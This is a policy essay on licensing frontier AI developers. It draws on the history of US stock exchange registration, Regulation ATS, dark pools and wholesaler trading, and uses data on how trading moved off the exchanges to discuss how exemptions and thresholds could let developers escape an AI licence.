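# Licensing frontier AI developers without creating exempt off-exchange loopholes

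## Trading venues, AI developers and what a licence does

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, though each law and bill draws that line in its own place. Several American proposals would require these developers to hold a licence: permission from a public authority, which the developer needs before it acts and which the authority can take back. As of December 2026 no US statute does so. (The federal government does exercise some informal control over when new models come out.)

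US stock exchanges have needed a form of licence since 1934, when the law began requiring them to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets. But the law also lets the same shares trade elsewhere, and by 2025 about half of US share volume traded off the exchanges. Any AI licensing law will raise the same problem of how much activity stays under the licence once some is allowed outside it.

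### Licence, exemption and threshold

The main alternative to a licence is liability, which lets anyone go ahead without prior permission but makes whoever causes harm pay afterwards, usually because somebody sues. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Smith (2024) traced the support for AI licensing to this difference in timing: if a model's worst harms could be severe, a rule that takes effect only after they happen may come too late.

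Licensing probably differs from liability in more than timing. A developer that could cause losses larger than everything it owns has little reason to fear damages beyond what it can pay, and a victim who cannot trace the harm to a particular model has nobody to sue. A licensing authority can act without a victim or a solvent defendant. It can set conditions on how a developer secures and tests a model, check compliance while the work is under way, and stop the work.

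The catch is that the authority has to know beforehand what safe conduct looks like. Smith conceded in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI models was in its infancy, and also warned that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. A court hearing a damages claim at least knows what went wrong. (Nothing forces a choice between the two, and the best-known US proposal would have had both.)

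An exemption frees a person or activity from a licensing requirement, with or without conditions. A threshold is a measured size, such as trading volume or computing power, at which a duty begins, so in practice it works much like an exemption for anyone below it. Section 5 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 ties an exemption to size. FindLaw's *Transactions on unregistered exchanges* reproduces the section, which makes it unlawful for any broker, dealer or exchange to carry out a securities trade on an exchange unless the exchange has registered or the SEC has exempted it. The SEC can grant that exemption when registration would be impracticable and unnecessary "by reason of the limited volume of transactions".

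The ban covers the brokers and dealers who use an unregistered exchange as well as the exchange itself, so an unlicensed venue has trouble finding lawful customers. The size exemption sets no numerical threshold, so a small exchange has to apply for it and the SEC decides whether to grant it.

### Who needs the exchange licence

The 1934 Act also requires brokers, who trade on behalf of customers, and dealers, who trade for their own account, to register. Most firms do both, so they are usually called "broker-dealers". An exchange has many more duties. The SEC staff memorandum *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015) lists the main ones. An exchange's rules must guard against fraud and manipulation, allocate fees equitably, avoid unfair discrimination and needless burdens on competition, and let nearly any broker-dealer become a member. The exchange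 files its rule changes with the SEC. It also polices its own members, which makes it a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision.

Registration also brings privileges. Exchanges earn money by selling market data, and they have limited immunity from private lawsuits over their regulatory work. Other venues have to respect the best prices an exchange displays.

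Defining an exchange turned out to be hard. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes how Rich Lindsey, who ran the SEC's markets division, asked his staff in 1998 what counted as an exchange, at a time when electronic trading venues were multiplying. About a month later, his associate director brought him two thick binders of everything anyone had written on the subject, but Lindsey pushed them back across the table and asked again.

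Whether a trading venue counts as an exchange depends on what it does, whatever the company calls itself. As the SEC restated the test in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a venue is an exchange if it brings together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and uses established, non-discretionary methods for those orders to interact.

Many electronic venues meet that test but do not register as exchanges. These alternative trading systems (ATSs) are exempt under Regulation ATS, a set of rules the SEC adopted in 1998. To qualify, a system must register as a broker-dealer, join an SRO, keep records of its trading and not act as an SRO itself. If it trades listed shares, it must also publish a description of how it works, which the SEC has to declare effective before the system opens. The 1998 release, quoted on the legal SECond Opinions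 Blog, described the effect as letting venues "choose to be regulated either as exchanges or broker-dealers". An ATS is therefore still licensed, but under a lighter regime that usually lets it pick its customers, change its practices faster and leave policing to others.

Regulation ATS also sets a volume threshold for exempt systems. A system that handles 5 per cent or more of the average daily volume in a share in four of the previous six months must offer fair access to its services in that share. If it also displays orders, it must feed its best prices into the public data stream.

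A wholesaler avoids regulation as an exchange in a different way. It is a dealer that fills brokers' customer orders from its own account. Because it is the buyer or seller in each of those trades and never matches multiple buyers with multiple sellers, it falls outside the definition of an exchange and needs no exemption. Someone who looked for gaps in the 1934 Act by reading its exemptions would therefore miss wholesalers.

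### One order, four destinations

Suppose an investor uses a broker's phone app to buy 500 shares of a listed company at the best available price, when the highest bid displayed on the exchanges is $20.00 and the lowest offer is $20.04. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organization for US brokers. Its *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025) explains that the broker first checks the order against the law and its own policies, then decides how to get it filled. Software does nearly all of this. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) sorted the possible destinations into four types: registered exchanges, alternative trading systems that display orders, dark pools, and dealers that fill orders themselves.

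If the order goes to an exchange, it meets the displayed offer at $20.04 and the investor pays $10,020. Anyone could have seen that offer beforehand. The exchange's published rules, typically best price first and then earliest order, settled which seller got the trade. (Exchanges accept some hidden orders as well, so "dark" and "off-exchange" do not mean quite the same thing.)

A displayed ATS, or electronic communications network, shows its orders to its subscribers. If one of these venues is showing an offer at $20.03, the order fills there for $10,015. The wider public may never have seen the offer, because a system below the 5 per cent threshold need not send its prices to the public feed. Displayed ATSs have become rarer since 2010. According to the SEC's 2026 release, no ATS that trades listed shares now puts its quotes into the consolidated public data, although some still show them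 to subscribers or through data vendors. Part of the reason is that some of these networks became licensed exchanges. The SEC Historical Society records that Island, one of the largest, applied for registration in 1999 and that others followed in the early 2000s.

A dark pool displays nothing before a trade. Here the order might match a hidden sell order at the midpoint, $20.02, for a total of $10,010. FINRA's *Where Do Stocks Trade?* describes dark pools as places for institutions to make large trades anonymously, and most small investors never deal with one directly. A 500-share order in a dark pool is more likely to be part of a pension fund's much bigger purchase, which the fund's broker has split up to avoid moving the price.

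The app's broker most likely sends the order to a wholesaler. The SEC reports that retail brokers route most of their customers' immediately executable orders that way. The wholesaler sells the investor 500 shares from its own account at, say, $20.035, half a cent under the public offer, for $10,017.50. It may pay the broker for having sent the order. It displays no price in the public data, and it can decide whose orders it will take. (Some of the same firms run single-dealer platforms, which do something similar for institutions.)

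All of these off-exchange routes are regulated. The Act's opening provisions, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Title 15*, name both exchanges and over-the-counter markets as matters of national public interest. In 1938 Congress extended self-regulation to over-the-counter markets, which led to the creation of FINRA's forerunner. FINRA explains that every off-exchange trade in a listed share must now go through a registered broker-dealer supervised by the SEC and FINRA. The firm must report the trade to a FINRA facility, and the report then appears alongside those from the exchanges on the consolidated tape, the public record of trades.

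The investor's broker also owes a duty of best execution wherever the order goes, which requires it to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available. The trade-through rule requires venues on and off the exchanges to have procedures to avoid filling orders at prices worse than the best displayed on an exchange. In the example, this caps the price at $20.04 at all four destinations, with some exceptions. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the rule. Repeal would leave the duty of best execution in place. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported that proposals for changing the wider rulebook could come in early 2027.

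The lighter treatment of off-exchange venues mostly concerns what happens before a trade. These venues generally need not show their prices to the public or admit everyone who wants to trade, and they do not have to put every rule change through the process that exchanges must follow.

### Two meanings of "over the counter"

People in finance call all of this off-exchange trading "over the counter" (OTC), and the SEC calls a wholesaler an "OTC market maker". The phrase also has an older, broader use that covers unlisted shares, most bonds and privately negotiated derivatives, none of which trade on an exchange. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on another asset or price, such as an interest rate.

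Off-exchange trading in listed shares is easy to confuse with trading in private derivatives, but the two raise different problems. A listed share is the same share wherever it trades, so anyone can measure how much trading has left the exchanges and ask why. Private derivatives had no licensed venue to leave, so a legislature had to decide whether to supervise a whole market for the first time and, if so, what to exempt. From here on, "off-exchange" refers only to trading in listed shares.

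### Where an AI licence could attach

AI development happens in stages rather than on trading venues. Smith divided the making of a frontier model into three: hardware, training and deployment.

To train a model, a developer first needs a data centre with thousands of specialised chips, which it may own or rent from a cloud company. The model starts as random numbers, and the chips adjust these repeatedly using enormous amounts of data until the model can write software or solve mathematics problems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and drafters like it as a threshold because it is a single number. Deployment means putting the model to use, usually by giving customers access through a website or an app. Some developers instead release open-weight models, as Meta did with Llama, by publishing the trained numbers for anyone to download and modify.

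Smith used Microsoft and OpenAI to show how licensing could work at every stage. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which OpenAI trained its models. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model in an approved centre, and later for a deployment licence to offer it to customers. A simpler law could require one licence before any development starts, with conditions that the developer must keep meeting. Or it could require a licence only for deployment, which the authority would refuse if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

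Smith was wary of any scheme that covered only deployment, and the reason seems sound. A foreign state could steal a powerful model trained in a badly secured data centre before the developer has applied for permission to release it, and refusing permission would then achieve nothing.

Part of the article is out of date. It favoured the Commerce Department as one possible licensing authority partly because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given the department new AI duties, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The article's map of stages has aged better, though it leaves unclear whether a developer that uses a finished model only inside its own organisation has deployed it.

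### The proposals so far

Congress was discussing AI licensing by mid-2023. In June, the executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. Its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body and its second was legal accountability for harms, so the senators proposed licensing and liability together.

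Under the framework summarised in Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies would have to register if they developed sophisticated AI models or models for high-risk situations. The oversight body could audit applicants, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*. But the framework was an outline, without the definitions and thresholds that would determine which companies were covered. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as proposed and not enacted.

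Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were available to US users, if they were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. A developer wanting to deploy such a model would have had to run a government-designed evaluation, send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department and give written notice. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have forbidden deployment if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Fines would have run up to $1 million a day, and knowingly deploying a forbidden model would have carried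 up to ten years in prison.

The bill covered all three of Smith's stages. Owners of large data centres would have had to report them, with a cut-off of 10^20 operations per second. A centre at the cut-off, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check their foreign customers. But deployment was the only stage at which the office could stop anything, and the bill defined "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody.

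It is debatable whether S.5616 would have created a licence in the strict sense. A licence requirement bars an activity until the authority approves it. The bill provided that the office "may" open a review, and it banned deployment outright only for models that the office had already forbidden. It also gave the office no express power to withdraw a model after release. The scheme was closer to compulsory notice with a veto, although the Commerce Secretary could have written timing rules that made developers wait.

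The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed there. The FRONTIER Act, a more recent attempt, is not law either.

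## Establish how much trading left the exchanges, and why

Nobody can yet measure how AI developers would respond to a licensing law, but for share trading the measurements go back almost thirty years.

### The count from 1998 to 2025

According to the SEC's *Regulation of Exchanges and Alternative Trading Systems*, the 1998 release that adopted Regulation ATS, alternative trading systems (ATSs) already handled more than 20 per cent of orders in Nasdaq-listed shares and almost 4 per cent of orders in exchange-listed shares. These figures exclude whatever dealers traded off the exchanges without using an ATS, and they count orders, whereas the later figures count shares traded. Nasdaq was a dealer market in 1998 and did not become a registered exchange until 2006, so the 20 per cent mostly reflects a move from one kind of off-exchange trading to another. The 4 per cent comes closer to showing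 how little trading had left the licensed exchanges through ATSs.

Many of the later estimates come from the brokerage Rosenblatt Securities. *Dark trading and price discovery* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2015) cites its estimates that dark trading rose from 17 per cent of US volume in July 2008 to 37 per cent in June 2014. *Patterns of Dark Pool Regulation* (Polcyn, 2025) also gives 37 per cent for 2014, but as the share for all off-exchange trading.

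"Off-exchange" and "dark" meant nearly the same thing by 2014, but not in 2008, when some of the biggest off-exchange venues were electronic networks that displayed their orders. One of them, BATS, became an exchange in late 2008, and the two run by Direct Edge followed in 2010. Their volume was then counted as exchange trading, although the trading itself had hardly changed. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš warned that counts of off-exchange trades from before these conversions are a poor measure of dark trading.

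The data for the past decade are cleaner. The off-exchange share is the number of shares in trades that firms report to FINRA's reporting facilities, divided by all shares traded in the US. *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), from SIFMA, the main trade association for US broker-dealers, shows this share rising from 35.2 per cent at the start of 2016 to 50.2 per cent at the end of 2025. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* puts the full-year figure for 2025 at 50.61 per cent, up 3.61 percentage points on 2024, making 2025 the first year in which most trading took place off the exchanges.

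Trading on the exchanges grew between 2016 and 2025, so it is a little misleading to say that trading "left" them. SIFMA's monthly totals imply that registered exchanges handled about 115 billion shares a month at the start of 2016 and about 174 billion at the end of 2025, while off-exchange volume rose from 62 billion to 176 billion. Exchange volume grew by about half and off-exchange volume nearly tripled, with roughly two-thirds of the new trading taking place off the exchanges.

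The headline figure also depends on counting shares instead of money. In February 2026, SIFMA put off-exchange trading at 47.8 per cent of shares traded but only 42.7 per cent of dollar value. Cheap shares cause the gap. Buying 10,000 shares at 50 cents adds twenty times as much to the share count as buying 500 shares at $20, but costs half as much.

Some trading in the other half of the market, on the exchanges, is also hidden. Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*, a companion series on dark trading, found that hidden orders on exchanges accounted for 11.09 per cent of US volume in December 2025. That leaves less than 40 per cent of volume for displayed orders and exchange auctions combined.

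### The partial return in 2026

The trend reversed at the start of 2026. Liquidnet, which runs dark pools for institutional investors, reported that spring in *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026) that off-exchange volume had exceeded exchange volume in all but three months of 2025, but that trading was now moving back to exchanges. Virtu (2026), a trading firm and large wholesaler, put the off-exchange share in March at about 46.5 per cent, the lowest since June 2024.

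The return to exchanges did not last. Virtu's figures showed the off-exchange share back at 48.9 per cent in April, and *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), from Cboe, one of the three big exchange companies, put it at 50.1 per cent in July. The August edition of Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) recorded a further gain of 0.39 points, which suggests a share of about 50.5 per cent. In October, Traders Magazine's *STA Panels Assess Non-Traditional Liquidity* (2026) still described off-exchange venues as gaining ground. So the share was roughly back to its 2025 level after a dip of about four points.

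According to Liquidnet, the off-exchange share of the market dipped even though trading on ATSs, the venues that use the exemption, rose from 12 per cent of the market in 2025 to 14 per cent. Trading with dealers fell from 38 to 34 per cent.

### Dark pools and wholesalers

Most off-exchange trading takes place with dealers. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) attributed 18.7 per cent of the year's off-exchange volume to ATSs and 81.3 per cent to dealers trading for their own account, or about 9.5 and 41 per cent of all US volume. Liquidnet's figures give ATSs a slightly larger share of all volume, at 12 per cent, and dealers 38 per cent.

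Rosenblatt reported a much higher figure for dark pools, 17.74 per cent of US volume, but its count includes single-dealer platforms. Even by that count, nearly two-thirds of off-exchange volume is retail wholesaling, trades that brokers arrange by hand, and trades at the exchanges' closing prices.

Dark pools also account for little of the long-run growth. Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, cited an SEC count of 32 dark pools with 7.9 per cent of US volume in September 2009, and industry estimates of about 12 per cent by mid-2011. In 2025 there were still just over thirty ATSs, with between 9.5 and 12 per cent of volume. The definitions differ slightly, but only a very large error could hide a large increase. The share of all off-exchange trading rose by more than 13 percentage points between 2014 and 2025.

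Off-exchange trading grew after 2011 largely through dealers, who never needed the Regulation ATS exemption from exchange registration. A cap on ATS volume in 2011 would therefore have missed the main source of growth, even though Regulation ATS is probably the best-known exemption and dark pools attract most of the suspicion.

### Why the trading moved

Trading probably did not move off the exchanges only because off-exchange venues escaped the duties of an exchange. Venues have been able to choose between registering as an exchange and complying with Regulation ATS since 1998, and dealers were outside the definition of an exchange throughout. Those rules stayed much the same while the off-exchange share rose by 15 points between 2016 and 2025, so something that did change must have contributed to the rise. The rules may still explain why the new trading went to off-exchange venues.

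Some of the early growth came from a change in competition policy. Zhu explained that before 2005, dark pools had a low market share and mostly served institutions that wanted to trade large blocks quietly. Regulation NMS, a package of SEC rules adopted that year and fully in force by 2007, abolished rules that protected the older exchanges' slow, manual quotation systems. Faster electronic venues, including dark ones, then multiplied.

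Exchange fees gave brokers another reason to leave. A broker pays a fee to trade on an exchange, but if one customer is buying what another is selling, the broker can match their orders in its own dark pool and avoid the fee. Zhu called this a strong incentive for brokers to set up their own pools.

Minimum price steps also push trading off exchanges. For shares priced above a dollar, an exchange generally can't display prices in steps smaller than a cent, but a wholesaler can fill an order at a fraction of one. This is how the wholesaler in the earlier example could sell at $20.035 when the best public offer was $20.04. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš cited work by Kwan, Masulis and McInish, who classified US off-exchange trades by five types of venue and found that traders often use dark venues to get these finer prices. This seems to fit the exemption theory. The minimum step drives trading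 away only because it binds exchanges more tightly than their competitors, which is the effect we would expect from an exemption from exchange duties.

However, finer prices alone don't seem to bring retail orders back. Cboe runs a programme on its BYX exchange that lets traders offer retail customers price improvements of a tenth of a cent. In 2025 the programme handled 2.8 million shares a day, or about one in every 6,300 of the 17.6 billion traded across the market. BYX is a small exchange, and a bigger one might have done better (Cboe extended the programme to its larger EDGX exchange in April 2026). Still, the programme would probably have drawn more orders if price steps were the main obstacle.

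Wholesalers' payments to brokers, known as payment for order flow, could be what keeps retail orders off the exchanges. Dealers want retail orders because the people placing them seldom know anything that is about to move the price. Australia bans such payments. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš reported an official estimate that only 4 per cent of Australian retail trading took place off the exchange in September 2010, whereas in the US almost all immediately executable retail orders went to wholesalers.

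The payment ban may not explain all of that large difference. Australian dark pools could trade only at the midpoint or at prices the exchange itself could use, so they couldn't offer finer prices. Australia therefore lacked two of the suspected causes, and the comparison can't show which one mattered.

Retail trading has also grown. SIFMA cites an estimate that retail investors accounted for 21 per cent of US share volume in 2025, against about 10 per cent historically. If retail's share was 10 per cent in 2016 and every retail order trades off the exchanges, retail growth alone would have lifted the off-exchange share from 35 to about 43 per cent, a little over half of the actual rise. The rest would have to come from other traders, who would have gone from doing about 28 per cent of their trading off the exchanges to about 37 per cent.

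This rough calculation probably overstates how much of the shift retail trading explains, because some retail orders do reach the exchanges. Retail orders on Cboe's exchanges alone made up 3.2 per cent of US volume in 2025. The retail boom also can't explain the shift by itself, since in a market like Australia's, where retail orders went to the exchange, more retail trading would have raised the exchange's share.

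Low-priced stocks were historically the biggest driver of off-exchange trading, according to Cboe, but they now explain less of it. The off-exchange share of trading in stocks priced below $1 fell by 0.4 percentage points in 2025. The year's gains in off-exchange share came from stocks priced between $1 and $5 and between $10 and $25.

The monthly figures for 2026 point the same way. In March, Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) showed sub-dollar shares gaining 1.72 points of total volume while off-exchange venues lost 1.31. In July, Rosenblatt had sub-dollar trading down by 6.08 points and off-exchange venues up by 1.27. If cheap shares were driving the total, it should have moved the other way in both months. (In February both did fall together, which may be why Liquidnet linked the early-2026 dip to penny stocks and retreating retail investors.)

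The lighter duties look more like a precondition for the move off exchanges than a complete cause of it. They allowed dealers and dark pools to offer things that exchanges could not. Fees, payments to brokers and a wave of new retail investors then determined how much people used what they offered. The size of each effect is very uncertain.

### What would separate the causes

To separate the causes, someone has to change one while the others stay the same, ideally for only some shares. A rule the SEC approved in September 2024 comes close. It sets a smaller minimum price step for some shares and lowers the cap on the fees that exchanges charge for access to their quotes. The SEC later set the start date for November 2026, though Liquidnet reported in the spring that the date was in question.

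The smaller price step would apply only to shares that already trade with narrow spreads (the gap between the best bid and the best offer), while the fee cut would apply much more widely. If trading returned to the exchanges mainly in the shares with the smaller step, that would point to price steps as a cause. A similar return across all shares would suggest that fees matter more. If very little trading returned, payment for order flow and the freedom to choose customers would become the most likely causes. The results would be harder to interpret if the SEC repealed the trade-through rule at about the same time.

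Testing the exemption itself requires a change in its terms. Canada began requiring smaller dark trades to improve on the exchange price in October 2012, and Australia did the same in May 2013. ASIC (2014), the Australian securities regulator, reviewed its own rule, with supporting research by Comerton-Forde, and concluded that it had achieved the desired outcomes. A change like this isolates the effect of one condition of the exemption, but it can't show what would happen if off-exchange venues had to take on every duty of an exchange.

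### Whether dark trading harms prices

The move away from exchanges might not matter much if prices stayed as good. The usual worry is about price discovery, the process by which trading brings a share's price into line with what people know about the company. Many dark pools take their prices from the exchanges and contribute nothing directly to setting them. If enough orders move to dark pools, exchange prices might reflect too little information.

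Zhu's model shows why this need not follow. In the model, informed traders know something about a share's value, while liquidity traders buy or sell for other reasons, such as needing cash. Each trader chooses between an exchange, which always fills the order but charges the spread, and a dark pool, which offers the midpoint price but fills an order only if someone has sent an opposite one.

Suppose a dark pool receives orders to buy 150 shares and sell 100. Liquidity traders want to buy 100 and sell 100, and informed traders who expect good news want to buy the other 50. The pool can match only 100 shares, so every seller trades, but each buyer has about a 67 per cent chance of trading. The informed traders all face that chance because they are all buyers. The liquidity traders are split evenly between buyers and sellers, so their average chance is about 83 per cent.

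In the model, informed traders therefore have more reason to use the exchange, because their information tends to put them all on the crowded side. As liquidity traders move to the dark pool, the orders left on the exchange carry more information, and the exchange price becomes more accurate. But dealers who quote on the exchange lose money to informed traders more often, so they widen their spreads, which makes trading there more expensive.

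Zhu cautions that the model does not show that dark pools make people better off overall, and that the benefit shrinks when private information stays useful for longer. The result also depends on the risk that a dark pool won't fill an order. Wholesalers normally do fill retail orders, so the model is of little use for understanding the largest part of US off-exchange trading.

Other theorists reach the opposite conclusion. In *Strategic Informed Trading and Dark Pools*, Ye and Zhu (2018) model a single large informed trader who can use both exchanges and dark pools. (This is Wei Zhu, not the Haoxiang Zhu of the earlier model.) In their model, dark pools gain market share when such a trader is active, and price discovery gets worse as the trader's information becomes more valuable. They found support for this in the trades of activist investors, who buy stakes in companies before pressing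 for changes. The disagreement depends on whether informed traders avoid dark pools or use them to hide their trades.

Simple comparisons over time can't show whether off-exchange trading helps or harms the market. In March 2026 the off-exchange share of trading hit its low for the year, and Virtu found that the typical spread on a large US stock widened from 6.9 to 7.7 hundredths of a per cent. In April the off-exchange share recovered and the spread narrowed to 6.4. Those figures alone would suggest that off-exchange trading improves the market, but Rosenblatt's figures for March also show the VIX, a standard measure of expected volatility, up by a third, and spreads widen when prices are volatile.

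Comerton-Forde and Putniņš had much better data. They studied the 500 largest shares on the Australian Securities Exchange from February 2008 to October 2011, when it was the country's only stock exchange and every trade was reported to it immediately. They could separate block trades, worth at least A$1 million each or A$5 million as a portfolio, from smaller dark trades. For each share on each day, they measured how well past price movements predicted later ones. In an efficient market, past movements should predict very little.

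Traders may move to dark trading because prices are already working poorly, rather than dark trading making prices work poorly. To separate the two, the study used changes that affected the amount of dark trading for unrelated reasons. One was the removal in November 2009 of a rule that required brokers to show an order on the exchange for ten seconds before trading it in the dark. This made dark trading easier without directly changing how well prices worked. Another was the growth in the number of broker-run dark pools from four to sixteen over the period.

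Small amounts of dark trading were harmless or even helpful. Once it passed about 10 per cent of the money traded in a share that day, prices became less efficient than they would have been with no dark trading. Going from 10 to 20 per cent had a moderate effect, worsening the measures of price efficiency by 10 to 15 per cent of a standard deviation on the simpler estimate and by 19 to 26 per cent on the estimate that used the rule changes. About 12 per cent of the shares were above the 10 per cent threshold on most days in the first ten months of 2011.

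Comerton-Forde and Putniņš warned against judging prices by comparing their 10 per cent with a market-wide total such as the 50 per cent in the US. Their figure applies to one share on one day, while market-wide totals give extra weight to heavily traded shares, which tend to trade more in the dark. Australian dark trading also resembled trading in American dark pools, not wholesaling. Nasdaq's chief economist told a Senate committee that the danger point for US shares was much higher, at 40 per cent of a share's volume, though Nasdaq competes with dark venues for orders.

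Studies of US dark pools have conflicted, perhaps partly because researchers had data from so few of them. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe one study that used data from 11 of 32 pools and found that dark trading narrowed spreads, and another that used data from a single pool and found wider spreads.

Newer work suggests the answer depends on who holds the information and who can enter the pool. In *How Dark Trading Harms Financial Markets*, Halim, Riyanto and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which they controlled what each participant knew. Dark trading made prices worse when a few participants held the information. When many did, prices were no worse, but participants still lost out because they could not see all the available orders.

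*Differential access to dark markets and execution outcomes* (Brugler and Comerton-Forde, 2025) compared dark pools that restrict high-frequency traders, who use very fast computers to trade on tiny price changes, with pools that do not. Trades in the more restrictive pools leaked less information about investors' orders and carried less risk of dealing with somebody better informed. A study by Nguyet Nguyen, described in Brattle's *Informed Trading in Dark Venues*, similarly found informed trading in a dark venue that had to offer fair access, but not in venues that could restrict access.

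These results also suggest that trading moved partly because dark pools are free to turn customers away, which exchanges mostly cannot do. The lighter rule on access benefits the investors inside a dark pool, but some of the traders they avoid will go to the exchange instead, where others have to trade with them.

The best argument for dark trading is that it helps large investors. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a million shares. If other traders notice and push up the average price it pays by two cents, the fund's members lose $20,000. A venue that hides the order can prevent some of that loss. Polcyn reviewed the literature and concluded that most studies find dark trading neutral or positive for the health of the market, and that it makes trading easier for large investors. In the Australian data, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found no evidence that negotiated block trades harmed prices,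 and found that they could help until they reached about 40 per cent of a share's trading.

It is less clear how much of today's off-exchange volume this case covers. Liquidnet reported that the average off-exchange trade fell to 156.6 shares in April 2026, the smallest on record, and Rosenblatt found that block-focused ATSs fell to record-low market shares in 2025. Small trades don't prove that large investors have left, because brokers split those investors' orders into pieces. But the pieces are smaller dark trades, the kind that harmed prices in Australia once there were enough of them.

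## Decide which lessons carry over to AI

Dealers and dark pools won business partly because they did not have the duties of an exchange. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). A rule that really constrains the firms inside its boundary puts them at a disadvantage to the firms just outside, so business moves to those firms.

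That argument isn't specific to finance, so some version of it should hold for AI developers. Its strength depends on what a developer would lose by leaving the regulated system and how well it could operate outside it.

### The boundary problem

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report written during the financial crisis, describes how rules push business outside the regulatory boundary. An effective rule stops firms from doing something they want to do, which usually lowers their profits. Returns outside the boundary then look better, so customers and money move there. The regulated firms often follow by setting up connected businesses outside, as banks did before 2007 with legally separate investment vehicles.

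Britain had an earlier case in the early 1970s, when much of the lending for property came from "fringe banks" outside the controls on ordinary banks. These banks collapsed when the property market did in autumn 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended regulation to all banks.

The report treats some avoidance as normal and suggests that a rule nobody tries to get around may be ineffective. By that standard, if every developer accepted an AI licence without complaint, that would be some reason to suspect the licence was ineffective.

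The report notes that regulation can also raise profits, either because customers trust a regulated product more or because the rules keep competitors out. A firm deciding whether to leave has to weigh the licence's financial benefits against its costs.

### When leaving pays

A firm that cares only about money leaves when the cost of the licence exceeds the value of licensed status plus the cost of moving plus the expected penalty. In symbols, it leaves if

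C > V + M + pF

Here C is the cost of the licence, including testing, staff and sales lost to delay. V is whatever the firm can earn only with a licence, and M is the cost of moving. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught, p, multiplied by the punishment, F. (Staying is worth V − C and leaving is worth −M − pF, so the rule just compares the two.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs a developer $300 million a year: $60 million for testing and staff, and $240 million in sales lost while it waits for approval. If the developer moves abroad to avoid the licence, it loses customers who buy only from licensed developers and are worth $150 million a year. The move itself costs $200 million, or $50 million a year over four years. The developer also faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a $500 million fine for being unlicensed, which adds an expected $50 million a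 year. Leaving therefore costs $250 million a year, $50 million less than the licence, so the developer leaves.

The authority could keep this developer in the licensing system in more than one way. Raising the chance of detection to 25 per cent would lift the expected penalty to $125 million and the total to $325 million. Halving the delay would cut the cost of the licence to $180 million, which would be a bigger improvement and probably more popular.

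Now suppose the law contains an exemption that the developer can qualify for by reorganising on paper for $20 million, or $5 million a year. Using the exemption is legal, so the expected penalty is zero and the right-hand side falls to $155 million. Better detection no longer helps because there is no offence to detect, and the faster licence is no longer enough because it still costs $25 million a year more than leaving.

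The rule works better for activities than for whole firms. A broker can choose where to send each order, so it never has to leave the exchanges entirely. Similarly, a developer could license one model and keep its other work outside the licensing system.

The costs also fall unevenly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which applies ideas from financial regulation to frontier AI, warns that heavy compliance costs can entrench the largest developers because only they can afford to comply. A $60 million testing bill that is minor for a large developer could exceed a small developer's entire revenue. The small developer is therefore more likely to try to avoid the requirements or to give up.

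The value of licensed status varies even more. A Cato Institute commentary on proposals for an AI version of FINRA notes that FINRA membership is practically indispensable for most broker-dealers, so losing it can mean leaving the industry. For AI, the value of a licence depends largely on the size of the market it opens. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that the UK's limited market could leave it open to regulatory flight. The US can withhold access to a much larger market, but a licence is worth little if customers can lawfully buy the same product from an exempt developer.

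### Borrowing from the licensed side

Leaving costs less when a firm outside can use what the firms inside produce. An exchange has to attract enough competing orders to establish a price, and a dark pool that trades at the midpoint of the exchanges' quotes can skip this step. (Not all pools are this passive. Zhu notes that some that big brokers run keep a hidden order book, in which prices can move between the public bid and offer.)

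The trade-through rule makes it easier for off-exchange venues to borrow exchange prices. It bars only trades at prices worse than the best displayed quote, so, as the SEC points out, a venue that never displays a quote may still match the best one on an exchange. The SEC adopted the rule in 2005 partly to encourage traders to display their orders. The rule was meant to support the licensed venues, but it also helped their off-exchange competitors. National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) observes that the strong public quotes that resulted gave those competitors an easy reference price.

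Off-exchange trading must have some limit, since venues that copy exchange prices would have none to copy if they took every order. But half of US share volume can evidently trade off the exchanges without reaching that limit.

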